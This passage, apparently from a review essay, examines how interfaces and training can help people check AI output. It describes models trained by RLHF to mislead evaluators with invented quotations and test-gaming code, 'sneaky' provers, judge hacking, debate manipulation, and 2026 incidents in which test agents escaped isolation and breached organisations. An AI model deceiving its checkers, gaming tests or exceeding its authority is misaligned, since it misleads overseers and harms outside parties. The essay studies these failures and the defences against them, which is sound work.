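More checks also give the user more chances to make a mistake. In this scheme, the user rejects the claim as soon as one check fails, so someone who carries out 95% of checks correctly could reject a true claim about 40% of the time over ten checks. Zhang and colleagues prove bounds on both kinds of error, but the underlying probabilities have to be supplied for each application, and their simulations used models in place of people. For an essay or a treatment plan, nobody knows how likely a given question is to expose a mistake.

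### Training models to write checkable answers

Developers can also train a model to produce output that is easier to check, which tests Terry and colleagues' claim more directly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI call this property legibility in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a model to solve school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

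The team then tried a game between models, which ran in rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A much larger model, the prover, plays two roles. As a "helpful" prover it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and as a "sneaky" prover for incorrect ones that do.
3. The next verifier trains on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones.

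Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged them about as well as they had judged the model's solutions before any of this training, and the model solved many more problems than it had then. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, about 60% compared with about 80% according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a "legibility tax".

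Their experiment supports the idea that training can make output easier to check, at least for school mathematics, where the researchers already knew the right answers. Training for correctness alone made output harder to check, so better models don't automatically become easier to check. The sneaky prover's mistakes also became subtler, and contractors seemed to get worse at spotting them, although that last finding comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues consider potentially flawed.

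Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it, keeping the same answer. On school mathematics, the solver answered 57.0% of problems correctly and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the ordinary game. They used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

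A translator could become part of an interface, because it works on a finished answer without changing the solver. Like a surrogate process, the translated solution may describe a method the solver never used. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right, because they can check the translated steps directly.

### Raters need interfaces too

Interface design also affects training, because raters read and compare answers on a screen. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls designing these screens "more of an art than a science" and says the effects of small changes are not well studied. Response speed may matter too, because people can judge a model less intelligent if it answers too quickly.

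*Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* describes how the layout of a rating interface determines how much data a rater produces. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time. Each ranking yields between six and 36 comparisons, so they produced data much faster than if they had judged pairs. Another interface, used for training simulated robots, arranges the robots' movements on a circular chart by similarity and lets the rater compare one group with another. If each group contains five movements, a single choice provides information about 25 pairs.

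The layout can also change what raters say they prefer. Any training method has to assume something about how people choose, such as whether a rater comparing two clips of a car rewards the car that got further or the one with the better driver. Hatgis-Kessell and Knox (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make raters' choices fit such assumptions. They showed raters information that is normally hidden, trained them to judge in a particular way, or reworded the question. Each intervention had a significant effect for at least one assumption. A developer who ignores these effects may train a model on preferences that come partly from the feedback form.

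More detailed feedback can make up for having less of it. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (2025), a reward model built from 181 samples of designers' sketched feedback significantly improved every model the researchers tested. A sketch can show what to change, whereas a choice between two screens shows only which one the designer prefers.

Raters can make the same mistakes as users. If a rater with little time approves a fluent but wrong explanation, training encourages the model to write more like it. Researchers call it "judge hacking" when a model exploits its judges' biases. Better support for checking answers would improve the training data as well as users' decisions. Some users are also raters, because companies sometimes show users two answers and train on their choices.

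### One model in two deployments

Companies and researchers often describe a model as aligned on the strength of its benchmark scores. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that such scores can't establish how a product built on the model will behave. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C)

M is the model. S is the scaffolding, everything around the model that shapes its behaviour in use, including prompts, memory, tools and interface. C is the context, such as who the users are, what they are doing and who oversees them.

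Their example is two medical systems built on the same model. When a clinician asks about a drug interaction, the first system passes the question straight to the model and returns its first reply. The second has the model ask for any missing information about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies, and makes no recommendation until the clinician supplies it. A test of the model alone would give both systems the same score.

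The example is hypothetical, but the reasoning holds because M alone can't determine B if two systems share M and behave differently. Tests of the model can still be informative. For example, a benchmark could reveal that a model invents drug interactions, which would make it a worse basis for either system. How much a model test can predict depends on how much S and C vary between products and how strongly the model responds to them, which only experiments can measure.

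Vishwarupe and colleagues also claim that evidence from a lower level, such as a test of the model's answers, gives an upper bound on how well a deployed system will do. But in their own example, the second medical system handles an incomplete question better than the bare model does, so the bare model's score is not an upper bound. Scaffolding can improve or worsen behaviour, and their later experiment with different system prompts found large improvements in one model and none in another.

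One proposal is to replace a single alignment score with a profile. The profile would state the level of the claim, the evidence about the model and about interaction, the scaffolding, the context, and which combinations of model, scaffolding and context the evidence covers. Researchers could enter "not measured" where evidence is missing, which would at least show readers when a broad claim rested on a narrow test.

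### What 16 benchmarks measure

Vishwarupe and colleagues had two trained coders from outside the team read the documentation of 16 benchmarks to find out what existing tests cover. The coders scored each benchmark on eight dimensions, with 0 for absent, 1 for partial or incidental, and 2 for explicitly measured. They agreed on 120 of the 128 scores. The table shows how many benchmarks received each score.

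| Dimension | Scored 1 | Scored 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying what the user wants | 5 | 1 |
| User control over the process | 1 | 0 |
| Help for the user in checking the output | 0 | 0 |
| Remembering earlier turns | 3 | 4 |
| Building a shared understanding | 4 | 2 |
| Who does the work of correcting mistakes | 1 | 1 |
| Adapting to a particular user | 1 | 1 |
| Realistic workflow and oversight | 10 | 1 |

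Only τ-bench received a partial score for user control. It tests agents that use tools and follow company policies while talking to a customer. Its tasks take several steps, but it doesn't measure whether the customer can steer the process.

Using real conversations doesn't guarantee that a benchmark measures interaction. Chatbot Arena, where people chat with models and vote for the one they prefer, scored 4 points in total. Arena-Hard, which draws its prompts from Chatbot Arena, scored 1. Rifts, the benchmark of opening messages that need a clarifying question, scored full marks for clarification and shared understanding, but none for remembering earlier turns.

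The zeros for help with checking depend partly on strict scoring. One coder gave HELM, a broad collection of tests, a 1 because it includes measures of explanation. The other gave it a 0 because those measures serve researchers, and the team settled on 0 because it applied the stricter reading of the rubric to borderline cases. Under the rubric, a benchmark earns a 1 for "explanation, evidence, or rationale-like output", which could include benchmarks that ask for written reasoning. The coders seem to have been more generous elsewhere, since they gave MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, a 1 for realistic workflow.

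Looser scoring would turn some zeros into ones but would probably leave the column of twos empty. None of the 16 benchmarks tests whether a model's output helps someone find a mistake in it. Researchers test this with human participants, as in the experiments with Wikipedia passages and with Theta's sources, but those studies cost more to rerun than a benchmark whenever a new model appears.

### Three objections

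One objection is that only tests of the model are practical at scale, because they are inexpensive and repeatable and different laboratories can compare results. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that the field has put comparability ahead of validity, and that researchers could standardise the scaffolding and test every model inside it. This only partly answers the objection, because if the same scaffold affects models differently, a ranking under one scaffold may not hold under another. Testing every combination of five models, four scaffolds and three groups of users would take 60 tests instead of five. Developers will probably keep using model tests to choose a model, so the realistic demand is that they also test the finished product before making claims about it.

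Another objection is that companies already measure deployed systems through clicks, response times, returning users and completed tasks. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that these figures show whether a product meets the company's goals, not whether users can check its output. This reply is convincing because people can prefer designs that make their judgement worse, as in the experiment with pictures of meals. But a company's records can measure more than satisfaction. The software company in He and colleagues' study tracked how often developers later reversed a change, which is some evidence of whether reviewers had approved bad code.

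Critics could also say that the rubric comes from human-computer interaction, so an audit using it was bound to find that field's concerns missing from machine-learning benchmarks. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that the rubric isn't neutral and say that one based on, for example, resistance to reward hacking would complement it. This concession matters more than they allow, because three of the eight dimensions come from Terry and colleagues and another three draw on the Oxford team's own earlier work. The audit can therefore show that benchmarks omit these dimensions, but not that they are the most important omissions.

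Showing that would require evidence that systems with better scores on a dimension leave their users better off. For help with checking, the evidence so far is mixed, because sources and explanations can raise people's trust without improving their judgement. A benchmark that gave points for stating a confidence level and listing sources could reward systems for seeming helpful. To avoid this, its designers would first have to find out which features help real people catch mistakes.

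## Can an interface make up for a misaligned or opaque model?

An interface can make up for a model's faults only to the extent that its protections work even when the model ignores the interface's instructions or misreports its own work. For example, a "stop" button that shuts down the program running an agent works equally well with a good model and a bad one. Plans, summaries and lists of assumptions don't offer the same protection, because the model usually writes them and a faulty model can produce faulty ones.

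How much protection remains depends on what is wrong with the model.

| The model | Specification alignment | Process alignment | Evaluation alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads requests | Works if the user can correct it | Works | Works |
| Is opaque, but people can test its output | Works, and tests can state the goal | Covers only data, tools and permissions | Works for whatever the tests cover |
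| Learned to win approval | Works, but doesn't change what training rewarded | Rests largely on the model's account of its work | Needs evidence from outside the model |
| Conceals things or exceeds its authority | Does not bind the model | Works only where other software enforces it | Needs records the model can't alter |

### A model that misreads requests

A model that misreads requests is the easiest to correct, because its training hasn't made its mistakes hard to see. If an agent takes "convenient" to mean LaGuardia, its proposal will name LaGuardia, and the traveller can object.

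Models rarely respond to gaps in a request with questions, but an interface can prompt the user for the missing details. The longer template in Onagh and Nayebi's experiment made people settle edge cases before they gave ChatGPT the task, and TiCoder finds its questions by running candidate programs. Neither method requires the model to detect that a request is vague. The model may still fail to act on the answers, so TiCoder deletes any program that contradicts them.

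### Asking the model to help

Designers often try to get a model's cooperation by adding instructions to its prompt. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested how well this works in an experiment they reported in May 2026. They gave three models 15 questions about medicine, law and technology, 12 of them incomplete. Each model answered every question under four sets of instructions, which the researchers call scaffolds:

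- no special instructions
- ask for missing information before answering
- propose a plan and wait for the user to confirm it
- support checking, by stating uncertainty and assumptions and suggesting ways to verify the answer

This produced 180 transcripts. Two trained coders, who didn't know which instructions the model had received, scored each transcript from 0 to 2 for clarification, user control and verification support. When they disagreed, the lower score counted.

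The paper's example of a top score for verification support is a reply to a person who takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, and asks whether a potassium supplement is safe. The reply gives a moderate confidence level and states its assumptions, such as that the person has no hidden kidney problem. It also recommends a blood test and lists cases where the advice would be wrong.

The table gives the average scores for verification support on the 12 incomplete questions.

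| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Plan and confirm | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Support checking | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The instructions to support checking raised Claude's score from 0.42 to the maximum but did not change GPT-4o's. Llama scored highest with no instructions, although the differences in its scores could be due to chance (p = 0.063). Llama also scored zero for user control in all 60 of its transcripts, including those where the instructions told it to propose a plan and wait. A company that replaced one model with another could therefore lose a safeguard even if it kept the same instructions.

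Claude's perfect score is less impressive because the instructions asked for what the coders were scoring. No users took part, so the experiment can't show whether what the models displayed would have helped anyone check an answer better. Explanations and sources often raise people's trust without improving their judgement. Claude also offered about as much help with checking when a question was complete (0.75 on average) as when it was incomplete (0.79). That is reasonable, since a complete question can still get a wrong answer, but people who see similar caveats every time may stop reading them.

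The lisinopril conversation came from GPT-4o, and the paper presents it only as an illustration. As a single successful example, it is weak evidence of how often the safeguard works. In the blinded test, GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under the same kind of instructions.

### A good model behind a poor interface

A poor interface can also undermine a well-behaved model. In an example from *SPEAR*, an agent books a flight that lands at 12:30 p.m., half an hour after the traveller's deadline. A useful message would state the price and the delay, with buttons for finding an earlier flight and viewing the cancellation terms. Suppose the model writes that message, but the app shows only "Your flight is confirmed". The traveller arrives late even though the model reported the delay and offered a way to look for an earlier flight.

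An interface can waste a model's good behaviour in other ways. A well-judged question is useless if it is sent as a notification the user has switched off, and an accurate warning does little good under a heading that nobody opens. Testing the model alone would not detect any of these faults.

### An opaque model with testable output

People can rely on a system they don't understand if they can test what it produces. The computer check of the Kepler proof would have been just as convincing if an AI had written the proof, because the check depends only on the steps. Specification alignment is still possible with an opaque model, and writing tests is one way to achieve it.

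Process alignment covers less when the user can't follow the computation inside the network, but the user can still control what surrounds that computation without an explanation from the model. Terry and colleagues mention choosing which document collections a system may draw on, which outside services it may call, and whether the computation runs on the user's own computer or in the cloud.

Tests of the output can miss side effects, such as a TODO app sending its users' tasks to an outside company. A developer could look for such behavior by running the app in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and recording every connection it tries to make. The record would show the connection even if the code's comments and the model's summary didn't mention it. But it would cover only the test period, so an app that sent the data once a month might pass.

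The tests also have to come from somewhere other than the model, so that they don't share its misunderstandings.

A model's opacity matters much more when users can't test its output. A patient can't try a treatment plan twice and compare the results, so the doctor has to rely on outside evidence, a second opinion or the model's own explanation, which may leave out whatever determined the recommendation.

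### A model trained to win approval

Training can also make mistakes harder to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, the models chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for their choice. In the other, they wrote programs.

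The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and the other with a reward model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In a pilot study on programming, people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the programming model when its code passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

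Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| | Questions, rewards from similar judgements | Questions, rewards from general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that people accepted, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
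| Wrong outputs that people accepted, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Judgements that were mistaken, before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Judgements that were mistaken, after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

People approved more of the trained models' outputs, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. Carelessness doesn't explain this, since people checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

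Training changed the models' mistakes. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which exposed the mistake. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and it supported wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics that people found convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so people relied more on running it, and its wrong programs often passed every test they wrote. In one example, the evaluators' tests found errors in the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3% of the official tests, but found none in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

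Running a program is normally one of the best ways to check it, but it failed here because training had rewarded the model for passing the kind of simple test that people write. The official collection averaged 34 tests per problem, which made it much harder to pass by accident. An interface could offer users more tests, and less predictable ones, as long as someone other than the model supplied the right answers.

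Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, arguing that serious bugs may explain much of the effect. On the question-answering task, the training code kept only about the first tenth of a typical story, so the model usually could not know the answer. The reward models were never given the story, so they could only reward arguments that sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the three settings and used a newer model, accuracy rose along with the reward.

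The original team replied that they left out the story deliberately, because real raters in a hurry don't read long documents either. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part of the study with human judges or the programming experiment, where the code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. The 2024 numbers are therefore best read as showing what can happen when neither the raters nor the reward can check an answer, not how much ordinary training makes models mislead people.

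### Remedies for approval-seeking

The prover-verifier games that Kirchner and colleagues tried are one way to train against this. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested another in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model replaces the human raters. A Gemini model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged the solutions without seeing the right answers.

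When the solver trained alone, it learned to exploit the judge, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also trained as a critic, which earned rewards when the judge rejected a solution. The judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones then stayed about the same. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the solver was trained on the correct answers.

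The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. Developers need that stability when they have no answer key, because they can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and they should stop training.

In early experiments, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer text. The researchers limited its critiques to 150 words, which solved the problem but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. The experiment used an AI judge and problems with definite answers, so it can't show that people would be harder to mislead.

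In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, human judges became more accurate after reading a debate, but not after questioning a single AI that argued for one answer (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Taking a weighted vote of several judges' verdicts after a debate worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate is vulnerable to manipulation, though. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people judged AI debates, some of which included arguments designed to exploit cognitive biases. Across all types of manipulation combined, these arguments shifted verdicts towards the side that used them. A model rewarded for winning debates could learn to use such arguments. A debate feature in an interface would make users less dependent on one model's account, but they would still have to resist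 persuasive false accounts.

### A model that exceeds its authority

*SPEAR* describes a mild, invented case in which an agent pays with the traveller's personal card. Companies reported much more serious real cases in 2026.

In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be attacking mainly to learn how the test was scored.

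Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had misconfigured, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In September, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after internal tests in which the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

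These cases happened in the companies' own tests, so they provide little evidence of how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary use. Anthropic's case was also partly due to mistakes in how people had set up the tests. Still, the cases show that capable agents can do things nobody authorised, and that experienced developers can fail to contain them.

Specification alignment offers little protection against a misaligned model. A user and an agent can agree on what is out of bounds, but the agreement is only text in a prompt, and the model may act against it. Showing the user a plan doesn't help if the agent then does something else.

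An approval step works if separate software blocks the action until the user agrees, and if the agent has no other way to get the same result. The traveller's agent could not have charged the personal card if the booking site had required the traveller to confirm any change of card. If the prompt merely told the agent to ask first, the protection would depend on the agent obeying.

Evaluation alignment has the same limit. The agent's own report, "Your flight is booked", was accurate but incomplete. The traveller would have learned about the card from the bank statement, which the agent didn't write. An interface can make such records easier to find, for example by showing the bank's confirmation beside the agent's summary.

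When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it made a decision about the model itself. A clearer interface would not have kept the same model, with the same access to other systems, within its scope.

### Gulfs that may never close

Terry and colleagues exclude deceptive AI from their proposal. They also concede that it may be theoretically impossible to fully bridge any of their three gulfs for sufficiently advanced AI.

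The Specification, Process and Validation Gulfs may each stay open for a different reason. A very general system may have countless uses, including abilities that its developers never trained it for, so it may be unable to tell users everything it can do, which would leave the Specification Gulf open. Even experts can't interpret the operations of a modern neural network, so closing the Process Gulf would take enormous advances in interpretability research. The Validation Gulf may become impossible to close for many combinations of user and task as systems become more capable than the people who check their work.

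Terry and colleagues present these as possibilities and don't try to prove them. The word "fully" also matters, because a partial bridge across these two gulfs may be enough for most tasks. A traveller doesn't need to know everything an agent can do, only whether it can do what the trip requires. Someone who can't follow a network's operations can still decide which card it may charge.

The Validation Gulf is more worrying, because a model can give an answer that the user doesn't understand and no available test can check. Formal proof narrows this gulf for some problems, but nobody has a comparable checker for a treatment plan. If a more capable model proposes a plan for reasons that no doctor can assess, a better explanation may only make the plan sound more convincing.

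Terry and colleagues ask researchers to reduce each gulf as much as possible, through both interaction design and changes to the models. Another approach is to limit the damage a mistake can do, which doesn't require understanding the model.

### Protections that don't need the model's help

The strongest case for interfaces rests on making actions reversible, testing results independently and giving the system narrow permissions. All three measures can work with a model that is opaque, persuasive or disobedient. But each is partly a matter of system security, which means enforcing limits on what a program can reach or change.

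| Measure | What the interface contributes | What system security contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible actions | An undo button and a notice of how long it will work | Backups that the agent can't delete, and delays before payments become final |
| Independent tests | A display of which tests ran and which failed | Running the tests where the agent can't read or change them |
| Narrow permissions | A simple way for the user to see and set limits | Enforcing the limits in software outside the model |

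Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its bookings. If it can spend up to $5,000 on a card, the average loss could be as high as $50 per booking. If the bank refuses any charge above $400, the average loss from a single charge can't exceed $4. The limit doesn't make the agent more accurate, but it holds even if the agent hides the mistake and the traveller never checks.

The limit has to cover everything the agent can reach. A $400 limit on the company card would not have protected the traveller in *SPEAR*, because permission to use the booking page also gave the agent access to everything stored there, including a personal card.

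Some actions can't be reversed. A user can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't retrieve a private document once an outsider has copied it. The user therefore has to confirm irreversible actions beforehand. If the model may not do what it proposed, software also has to ensure that the action carried out is exactly the one the user approved. For a payment, that means the same amount, card and recipient.

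Narrow permissions also make an agent less useful, and people who tire of approval requests tend to grant broader permissions. Interface design doesn't enforce limits, but it affects whether people set them. If setting a spending limit takes ten minutes and a page of technical options, most people will leave the agent with full access. They are much more likely to set a limit if a clear screen offers "this airline, up to $400, this week only".

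Security measures can also fail. In the 2026 incidents, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated. Limits enforced outside the model don't depend on its cooperation, but people still have to build them correctly, and a more capable model will be better at finding gaps in them.

### Harm to people outside the conversation

A system can achieve all three kinds of alignment and still leave someone worse off. A shopkeeper might ask for a TODO app for the staff, approve the design and find that the app works as requested. If the app also sends every employee's tasks to an outside company, it harms the employees, and the shopkeeper may have no reason to check for this. Terry and colleagues consider only the person using the system, so a designer could answer their three questions without considering the employees.

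The rule for when a check is worth doing helps to explain why a satisfied user won't notice a mistake that harms someone else. In the earlier example, a check costs $5 of effort and saves $8 on average. If the loss falls on someone else, the check saves the user nothing, so a user who considers only their own costs will skip it, even though doing it would leave people better off overall. Making the check easier helps only if the user cares about the other person or expects to be held responsible for the harm.

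An interface can make harm to others more visible. Before an agent sends a message or publishes a page, it could list who will be able to see it, taking the list from the mail system or the website instead of the model's summary. A company could also require a second person to approve actions that affect customers. But a user who intends the harm will approve it. Protecting outsiders from that user requires limits the user can't change, including refusals trained into the model, restrictions set by the company, and laws that make someone liable for the damage.

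Outsiders may also be the first to discover what has happened. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. An interface designed only for the agents' operator would have given Hugging Face no way to report the problem.
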